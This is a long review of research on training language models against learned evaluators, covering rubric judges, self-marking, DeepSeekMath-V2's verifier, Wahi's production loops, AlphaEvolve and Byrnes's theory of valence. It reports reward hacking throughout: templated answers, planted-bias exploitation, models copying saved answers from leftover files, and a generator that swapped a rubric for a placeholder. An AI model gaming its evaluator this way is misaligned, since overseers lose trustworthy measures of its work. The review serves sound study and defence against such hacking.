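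Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, led to higher peak gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Penalizing the generator for diverging from its original version let it earn a higher score from the small reward model at a given distance from that version, but did not measurably improve its gold score at that distance. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early.

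The experiment dates from the time of GPT-3 and used a larger reward model as its ground truth. It therefore measured how a small evaluator's judgments diverged from a large one's, and it could not detect mistakes that both made.

### A model that marks its own work

Many evaluators today are language models following instructions, with no special training as reward models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this kind of evaluator on school mathematics, where they could check the results against real answers. Their generator was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, and each cycle of training had four steps:

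1. The generator wrote six solutions to a problem, each with a marked final answer.
2. The evaluator, which was the same model in its current state, read the problem, one solution and its answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?"
3. The reward for that solution was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes".
4. Training made the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

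Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, although the model was never given a correct answer. An otherwise identical model rewarded using the true answers did hardly any better over the same period.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training well past this point. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Some repeatedly stated the final answer, and others simply asserted that no other conclusion was logical. The evaluator seems to have had a bias like that of survey respondents who agree with whatever a question suggests, and the generator had learned to trigger it.

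In one run with more evaluators, the reward was the average score from the generator itself and three fixed models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found templates that most of the four models scored highly.

Giving the evaluator a few correct answers worked much better. When it received the correct answer before judging a random 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run. With 1 per cent, accuracy declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

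The logarithm in the reward may also have helped. If an evaluator without the answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for one solution and 0.90 for another, their rewards differ by about 0.1. If an evaluator with the answer gives 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a wrong one, the rewards differ by 6.9. Rentschler and Roberts did not divide the rewards by their spread, so one problem evaluated with the answer could count for as much as 70 evaluated without it. A scheme with rewards between 0 and 1 might need answers for more than 1 per cent of problems.

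A learned evaluator could also reward logical reasoning, which a comparison with the answer key did not check. In another experiment, the generator saw the true answer during training and had to explain how to reach it. At test time it saw a random wrong answer instead. Models rewarded for correct final answers, either by comparison with the key or by an evaluator asked "Is the answer correct?", had mostly learned to argue for whatever answer they saw. A model trained with an evaluator asked whether the solution followed logically from the problem ignored the false hint and solved over 80 per cent of the problems.

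A learned reward can complement an answer key. When a passage contradicted common knowledge, a model trained with an answer key alone followed the passage 62 per cent of the time. Adding a learned judgment of whether the passage supported the answer raised this to 70 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 62 to 57 per cent.

The 1 per cent result is among the most useful in this field, but it comes from one small model and from problems whose answer is a single number. For the errand planner, the equivalent would be asking the person after one outing in every hundred how tiring it had been. Those reports would be vaguer than an answer key, so the planner would probably need more of them.

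### Training on rubrics

Some questions, such as what to do about a persistent cough, have no answer key, so developers often use a rubric instead. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues asked how much of the improvement under such a reward is real.

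Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on medical and science questions with one of two judges. Before training began, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects. The panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had no part in the training.

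The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the judge has started to credit since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. It is the share of these criteria, by weight, that every member of the panel considers unmet. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

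The weak and strong judges made much the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug's dose but not its side effects. They also credited answers with claims they never stated, or accepted answers that were only on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and hardly changed during training.

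The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The generator trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The generator trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

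Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the generator learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities get closer. With the weak judge, their closeness peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept climbing.

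### Faults that no criterion mentions

Even a strong judge is limited by its rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after training with such a judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 86 per cent of the questions when it used the medical rubrics. When the panel judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78 per cent.

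On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by about 1 point with the stronger judge, compared with more than 2 points with the weak one.

The rubrics probably caused this. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for including things such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only about 9 per cent depended on whether claims were true or on the absence of something unwanted. A person can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer can mislead or ramble. The generator learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the balance of the rubrics and retrained the generator. Still, LLM judges are known to favour long answers, which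 makes these judges' preference for the shorter ones more convincing.

### Planting a bias to watch it grow

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases the generator will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this in June by adding a bias of their own. One judge gave each answer a normal rubric score. A second judge looked for a single feature, and the reward was

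reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The feature was a set of specific words, a blessing, a statement praising the answer it appeared in, or a specific layout. The researchers added a bonus for each one in training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of tasks with detailed instructions. They defined hacking as beginning when the bonus had opened a clear gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

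The generator, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of finding the feature were half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
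| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the generator found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, because training rewarded those answers and made the feature more common too. This is a concern with learned evaluators, since they pick up features like "easy walk" precisely because those features tend to accompany good answers.

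Once discovered, a bias seems to spread faster if the generator can easily produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95 per cent of the time but the layout only 66 per cent of the time, and the layout spread much more slowly. A more capable generator would presumably have produced the layout more reliably.

Hacking made the models worse at their tasks. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a stronger judge or a better rubric would have helped. A half-point bonus is also a larger and clearer target than most natural biases.

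The researchers built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones. Its best version located the start of hacking in all six runs, never more than six steps outside the range the researchers had calculated. Simpler monitors, which read the answers step by step, missed three of the six. A blessing at the end of one medical answer looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when every answer has one.

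### Repairing the rubric before training

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubrics overlook faults in an answer. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks in which the evidence did not support the conclusion that the question demanded. Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit its gaps. Depending on which model had written the rubrics, between 8 and 26 per cent of them scored a dishonest answer at least as high as an honest one.

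One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents provided contained no trials of prevention. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the documents supported no figure scored 36.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that tests a rubric for weaknesses before training and then repairs it. An attacking model writes a flawed answer that still meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the flawed answer now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital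 of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia would pass, so the revised rubric also checks the continent. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 70.1 per cent for unrepaired rubrics. Repair worked best when the attacker wrote deliberately bad answers that met the rubric. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but were not deliberately bad.

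Training with the repaired rubrics as rewards gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one test that corrects for answer length, they raised a small model's win rate from 15.6 to 24.3 per cent, while the best rival's rubrics raised it to 22.8 per cent. GPT-4.1 judged the results, which the researchers call only indirect evidence about reward hacking. They did not follow the generators over a long run to see whether quality peaked later or fell less. The rubrics also stayed short, averaging fewer than five criteria in one test collection, so a generator that trains for long enough will probably find a fault that the attacker missed.

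### Changing the criteria at every step

If the rubric is fixed and opening every answer with a tidy list satisfies "well organised", the generator is rewarded for that trick at every step, on every question with that criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the rubric each time it computes a reward. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair, and the selection changes at the next step.

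Models of three sizes were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives the average grade, out of 100, from steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Generator's size (parameters) | Full rubric | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
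| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The method helped in nearly every case, but it mostly just slowed the decline. For the largest model on science questions, the grade fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 with 30 per cent of the rubric left out, and 16.4 with 50 per cent left out. Stopping training at the peak, near step 200, would have worked better than any of these, but to find the peak, developers would have to pay for a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

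A mathematical result from Yang and colleagues may explain why the gain is limited. They show that, before the scores are divided by their spread, leaving out criteria at random changes an answer's average advantage over its group only by a constant factor. A trick that raised the reward before therefore still raises it on average. The only effect is that the reward varies more, especially for answers whose lead depends on one criterion, which may make those answers harder to learn.

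Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria cover much the same requirement and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant leaves out similar criteria as a group, so the whole requirement is missing half the time. This variant slightly improved the grades given by the stronger judge.

### Training the evaluator as well

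A fixed evaluator can also become outdated as the generator improves. CLOVER, a driving planner, addressed this by retraining its scorer on the generator's latest proposals, using labels from a hand-built rule. Open-ended writing has no such rule, but Qin and colleagues list several 2026 methods, including DynamicRubric, that adapt the rubric or the evaluator while the generator learns.

In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a learned evaluator for "deep research", in which a model searches for sources and writes a long report. Their system, SCORE, uses one model as both generator and evaluator. The evaluator chooses and weights the standards for each question, such as precise citation for a legal question. The generator writes eight reports, which the evaluator scores. A fixed controller, GPT-5.2,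 limits which standards the evaluator may choose and adjusts those limits every five training steps.

The evaluator also needs a reward, but nobody knows which standards are correct. SCORE rewards it when the eight reports reach similar conclusions, assuming that good standards lead to reproducible work. But reports can also agree because they repeat the same mistake. The evaluator, like the generator, can hack its reward. When the researchers froze the generator and trained only the evaluator, it chose superficial standards that produced uniform reports, and the share of valid citations dropped steeply.

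With both parts in training, SCORE improved reports by 2.5 to 5 points out of 100 across two base models and two search programs. Ordinary GRPO was erratic, and in one case reduced the score from 28.9 to 17.0. Another standard method, which trains on pairs of better and worse reports, came within half a point of SCORE in one of the two search programs. SCORE's clearest advantage there was in citations. With one base model, it raised the share of valid citations from 36 to 66 per cent, while the other method lowered it to 31 per cent. SCORE slightly reduced readability in all four combinations of model and search program.

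Joint training was also sensitive to the number of reports per question. Three gave too weak a signal for any real improvement, and ten made the model collapse, possibly because both parts then changed too quickly. The improvements are hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 both guided the training and graded the final reports, so Zhu and colleagues may partly have trained their model to write reports that GPT-5.2 scores highly.

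### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on its verifier

DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, gave its evaluator a firmer basis by training it on expert grades. The model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, which a rule-based answer checker cannot assess. Experts graded a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The developers then trained the evaluator, called a verifier, to read a proof, list its faults and predict the grade. It earned a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's grade.

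A verifier trained like this can give a bad proof the right grade for the wrong reason. It might miss the real error, invent another and still predict 0. The developers therefore trained a second evaluator, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults the verifier lists exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier no longer earned reward by inventing faults. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy, although the meta-verifier also measured that quality.

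The verifier's grade then became the main reward for the generator, which also had to assess its own proof:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment.

If a proof deserves a score of 0, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for rating it 0 and nothing for rating it perfect. If the proof deserves 0.5, an accurate rating earns 0.62 and a perfect rating earns 0.50. As long as the verifier grades correctly, the generator never increases its reward by overrating a proof, and it has an incentive to find and correct its errors before it finishes.

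As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The developers ran the verifier many times on each difficult proof and had the meta-verifier check every report of a fault. If enough reports held up, the proof got the corresponding low grade, and if none did, it got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human graders altogether.

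With a large amount of computation for search and revision, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results are strong evidence that a learned evaluator can guide training to a very high level without rewarding too many faulty proofs. Proofs are a favourable case, however, because a fault in a proof is a particular step that does not follow, and a second reader can check it. When an evaluator judges a walk too tiring, there is no comparable step to check.

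### Improvement without outside labels

DeepSeekMath-V2 started from expert grades. Other projects have tried to do without any outside labels, often by having a model answer a problem many times and treating its most common answer as correct. This reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give. If there are only two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60 per cent of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right 73 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 27 per cent of the time, and training on it makes the model worse.

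Bingxiang He, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues compared many such methods in a 2026 study of training without answer keys. Rewards from a model's own votes or confidence generally improved performance at first and then damaged it. The timing of the collapse depended more on what the model had learned beforehand than on the details of the method.

In R-Zero, a system that Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues published in 2025, one copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them, with a majority vote as the answer key. Larger models kept improving for more rounds than smaller ones before they declined. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that the smallest models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers. The share of majority answers that were right also fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds as the problems got harder.

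How far a model trained with a learned evaluator falls behind one trained with a true checker therefore depends on when one measures it. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, the self-marking model nearly matched the one with an answer key while both were improving on school mathematics, but later fell far behind. A developer without any true answers would have seen only a rising reward in both periods.

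### When another model stands in for the truth

Rentschler and Roberts could see the collapse because they had real answers, and human experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's competition proofs. The rubric experiments used the opinion of a stronger language model, or a panel of them, as the standard. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down and could not make it bend. That is right, but a bias's effect on grades can change during training. If the stronger judge dislikes lists and the generator writes more of them over time, its grades will fall even if the answers are no worse. The researchers also examined the answers and found more and more template-like text, so a real decline is the likelier explanation.

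Qin and colleagues measured how much the choice of stand-in can matter. They kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and the scores fixed, and changed only the setup of the model that decided whether an attacking answer was dishonest. The first version found 15 successful attacks, and the other two found 34 and 30. All three flagged the same 15 answers, so those are probably real. A different panel might likewise have produced an exploitation rate quite different from 65 per cent. The rise from 39 per cent is more trustworthy than either number, because the same panel judged the whole run.

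The runs were also short and the models small. Most of the generators had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one training run per setting. In the planted-bias experiments, self-praise took more than 450 steps to become common, so a 400-step run would not have revealed the problem. Qwen3-4B never exploited two of the biases, blessings in the instruction tasks and layout on HealthBench, but longer training or a more capable generator might have changed that.

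## Reports from systems in use

A few developers have published accounts of running generator-evaluator loops for months on real work, where a forgotten file or a default setting can affect the score.

### A loop that rewrites instructions

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that ran in production for several months on contract review, compliance checks and code quality. In a typical loop, a language model performed a task such as finding forbidden clauses in a contract. A second model, the generator, rewrote the first model's instructions, and an evaluator scored the results on a set of test cases. The loop kept the new instructions if the score had not fallen. The models stayed fixed, so the loop's changes were all in text that people could read.

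Wahi catalogued eleven failures and sorted them into four classes: bias in the LLM judge, faults in the program that ran the tests, wrong reference answers, and reward hacking.

The judge tended to score code too leniently. One program kept claiming memory without releasing it, which would crash it under sustained use. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive. The judge had found the relevant lines but drawn the wrong conclusion, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

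One early loop failed because of a default value in the program that ran its tests. The loop was adjusting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ratings. The generator replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it. The test program filled in a 3 for every missing rating, a default nobody had thought of as part of the scoring rule. A constant 3 can be closer to human ratings than a judge's actual ratings are. For example, if the human ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge's are 4, 5 and 4, the judge is off by 1.33 points on average, but a row of 3s is off by only 0.67. In the real loop, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the judge without a rubric as its best version.

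Wrong reference answers could make the loop remove good instructions. A program that imported human reviewers' decisions labelled a clause acceptable whenever its record lacked a certain piece of text. As a result, one agreement that lacked compulsory tax clauses was labelled compliant. The model correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it, so the generator deleted the tax rules from the instructions. Any evaluator that scored against that label, whether hand-built or learned, would have rewarded the same deletion.

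Some models also copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier tests. They scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases, compared with 68 per cent without access to files. In another loop, the judge scored explanations higher if they used certain technical terms, and the generator rewrote the model's instructions so that every explanation began with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23 to 80 per cent, although the model was no better at finding violations. Generators trained on rubrics learn similar tricks over hundreds of steps, while this loop only had to change the wording of the instructions.

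### A judge tuned on fifteen examples

One of Wahi's loops adjusted a judge that rated the code in a directory from 1 to 5. The judge gave exactly the reference rating for 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80 per cent), but for only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9 per cent). If the 54 included the 15, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent).

The 80 per cent was clearly a poor guide to the full set. The obvious explanation is that the instructions had come to fit the tuning examples too closely, but the labels may also have contributed. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories, and a language model, tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, rated the other 39. If the engineers' 15 were also the tuning set, the judge's agreement may have fallen partly because a model had rated the rest. Wahi acknowledges the mixed labels but gives the size of the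 tuning set as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

Rewriting the rubric did not improve the judge. Agreement fell from 46 to 43 per cent over four rounds of revisions, which added stricter definitions, limits on scores for known defects and instructions for the judge to check its reasoning. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 52 per cent. Wahi attributes the gain to the judge no longer writing reasons to fit a score it has already given.

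Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value, but the evidence is thin. In one run each, the final version matched 28 directories and the original rubric matched 25, and repeating a run typically changed such results by up to one case. The average error also fell from 0.67 to 0.57, so the new format probably helped somewhat.

### Fixed checks around the judge

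Wahi still uses LLM judges but no longer lets them make the final decision. In the revised system, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the instructions, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can apply the change, and it does so only if the draft passes a set of mechanical checks and the Teacher approves it. The agent then runs the tests again and reverses the change if the pass rate has dropped.

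The system has five layers of protection, most of which respond to a particular failure.

| Protection | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Models under test run in isolation, without old results | Models had copied saved answers |
| The models that draft and review changes have no tools and start afresh each round | A model that could draft, approve and apply a change could complete a bad one alone |
| A program rejects drafts that add too much, tell the model to fetch files or run commands, or break the output format | Persuasive wording can win over the Teacher but not a fixed rule |
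| Some test cases stay hidden from the models that draft and review changes | A higher score may come from memorising cases |
| Each set of tests includes a case that no honest answer can pass | A perfect score then indicates cheating |

The impossible case began as a mistake, when someone wrote a test whose expected answer was that a full stop is a fatal violation of the contract. The models that copied saved answers passed this test, which revealed the copying.

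Wahi counts 13 occasions in roughly 50 rounds when these protections stopped or reversed a change. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 89 to 33 per cent. Two other changes were rejected for adding too many examples, but they may not have been bad changes, because the generator's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed only one. The count also includes the placeholder rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

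Rerunning the tests was therefore the most useful protection, but it isn't fully independent of the judge. For contract edits and other free-form work, an LLM judge scores each case as a pass or fail, so the pass rate is a learned judgment even though the rule "keep the change if the pass rate has not dropped" is fixed. That rule would not have stopped the trick with technical terms, which raised the pass rate. Hidden test cases would not have revealed the trick either if the same judge scored them.

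The Teacher has a similar weakness. When it rejects a draft, the generator may revise it up to three times and retains the earlier objections. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better matched to what the Teacher accepts. Wahi acknowledges this and limits the retries partly for that reason.

Only one set of tests was large enough to provide much evidence that improvements carried over to new cases. In that set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 cases available to the generator and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 hidden ones. Because these counts are so small, the similarity between the percentages is weaker evidence than it appears.

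### Anthropic's separate evaluator

In a 2026 account, Anthropic describes loops that build whole applications using separate agents for planning, generation and evaluation, all running on its Claude models. The author, Prithvi Rajasekaran, is an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026).

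Rajasekaran separated generation from evaluation because agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test can check for a right answer. A separate evaluator still tended to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. People also judge their own arguments more strictly when they think someone else wrote them.

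The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves out most technical detail, because a mistake there would carry through to everything built on it. The generator then builds one feature at a time. Before starting each one, it agrees with the evaluator on what will count as finished. The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and scores it for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below a fixed minimum, the feature fails and the generator receives detailed criticism. The scores are learned judgments, but a person wrote the criteria and set the minimums.

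At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested features only superficially. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions to correct them. In an earlier experiment on web design, the evaluator was also given examples with detailed scores. In both cases, the evaluator was learning one engineer's standards. Wahi's judge shows why such an evaluator also needs testing on cases not used to tune it.

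For the main trial, Rajasekaran asked both a single agent and the full system to build a program for making simple video games. According to *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* (Phoenix, 2026), the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game did not respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, though a character could overlap with a platform and one wall was too high to jump. The evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

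The difference in quality is striking, but the trial does not show how much of it came from the evaluator. Each system was run only once, and the full system also had a planner and more than 20 times the budget. A fairer comparison would have given the single agent $200 too, perhaps for repeated attempts. In the design experiment, the generator's instructions included the evaluator's criteria. Its first drafts were already better than drafts made without any such guidance, so some of the improvement came from the instructions rather than the evaluator's feedback.

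When a stronger model became available, Rajasekaran stopped building one feature at a time and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. But the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone. It also could not hear the music, so its feedback helped little with musical taste.

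### AlphaEvolve and the scoring program

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a learned generator with a hand-built evaluator. Language models propose changes to a computer program, and the evaluator automatically runs and scores each version (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The best versions become the starting point for further changes. Users normally write the evaluator, and the generator cannot change it.

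One of AlphaEvolve's results was a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. The method taught in school needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve's needs 48. Such a method is easy to score because a computer can check exactly whether it gives the right product and then count the multiplications.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In most of this work, the language model wrote search programs instead of writing solutions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best solution it could, and might try millions of candidates. The scoring rule needs more care here than in a choice among 20 plans, because a search this large is far more likely to find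 a candidate that scores well only because of a flaw in the rule.

The searches found errors in the rules. Some problems require a quantity to be positive everywhere, but a scoring program can check it only at a limited number of points. A search can then find a solution that is positive at those points and negative between them. To fix this, someone must devise and write a stricter check. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of similar tools in computer systems research, recommends varied tests, precise scoring and limits on which parts of a program the generator may edit.

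A correct scoring rule may also give the search too little guidance. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score that counts the touching pairs is correct, but it does not change as two cylinders move closer together until they touch. Georgiev and colleagues got better results with a score based on the distances between cylinders.

Setting up one of the 67 problems usually took at most a few hours, but the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference is probably due largely to the problems themselves, since many of the 67 came with a quantity to maximise or minimise. AlphaEvolve removes much of the work of inventing candidates, but people still have to express what they want as a score.

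### What these accounts can establish

Reports from working systems are valuable because they cover parts of a loop that experiments usually leave out. A laboratory test of a judge would not normally include the program that replaces missing ratings with a 3, or the files from last week's run. Outside investigators can uncover such behaviour too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seem to have acted mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

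A single well-documented failure proves that that kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Wahi recorded failures that came up during other work, all with models from one family, and warns against using the list to estimate how often failures occur. Other researchers cannot rerun the system because it depends on the company's internal software.

Most builders do not compare their system with and without the evaluator at the same cost, and they often run each version only once, so their claims of improvement need stronger evidence. Insight Tech APAC (2026), the blog of a technology services firm, reports that most of the firm's striking early results for coding agents disappeared when it repeated the measurements. Using a fixed set of tests, the firm also found that its review step had approved code that passed as few as 12 of 38 unit tests.

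Builders also choose what to publish. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists gains such as a 20 per cent cut in unnecessary writing to storage in one of Google's databases, but no projects that failed. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, report every problem they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. The 2025 announcement also reported that, across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent and improved on it in 20 per cent.

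A developer who gives up on a learned evaluator has little reason to write about it, and one whose evaluator scored plans too highly may never find out. If nobody had audited Wahi's early loop, the judge without a rubric would have been recorded as a small improvement.

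## Arguments about what the generator should aim at and what the evaluator should answer to

A planner that runs without human audits needs something else to keep its evaluator accurate. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about what that could be and about whether a generator should aim at high evaluations at all. Their arguments mostly concern machines more capable than the planners tested so far, so they rely more on theory and thought experiments than on measurements.

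### Byrnes's theory of human judgment

The case for learned evaluators began with the fact that people judge plans without a formula. Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, has a theory of how the brain does this, and it includes something like a formula after all. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns its contents from scratch during life. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes fix most of its circuits. On this theory, the brain handles each thought in six steps:

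1. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, settles on one thought, such as a plan, a memory or the intention to stand up.
2. Hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, the Thought Assessors, read the thought. Each predicts a different signal, such as a sweet taste or tears.
3. Their predictions form a scorecard, which expresses any thought in a standard form that innate circuits can use.
4. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about things like pain and hunger. It releases hormones, triggers some movements and gives the thought an overall verdict, its valence.
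5. A thought with good valence persists and can control behaviour. If the valence is bad, the brain drops the thought and the Thought Generator produces another.
6. Both learned parts adjust. The Assessors get better at predicting their signals, and the Thought Generator gets better at producing thoughts with good valence.

The third step solves a problem that any fixed evaluator of learned ideas would have. Genes can contain a circuit that responds to "pain soon" or "sweet taste soon", but not one that recognises the thought of walking to the pharmacy, because human ancestors had no pharmacies. The Assessors learn which thoughts to translate into terms that circuit responds to.

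Suppose the thought "I'll take the hill" starts with a guessed valence of 6, because the route is short. On the way up, the person's legs ache and the Steering Subsystem gives a verdict of −4. In a simple learning rule, the guess moves some fraction of the way towards the verdict:

new guess = old guess + 0.3 × (verdict − old guess).

The guess falls to 3 after the first climb, 0.9 after the second and about −0.6 after the third. After that, the person dismisses the hill soon after thinking of it, though nobody has told them how many minutes a hill is worth.

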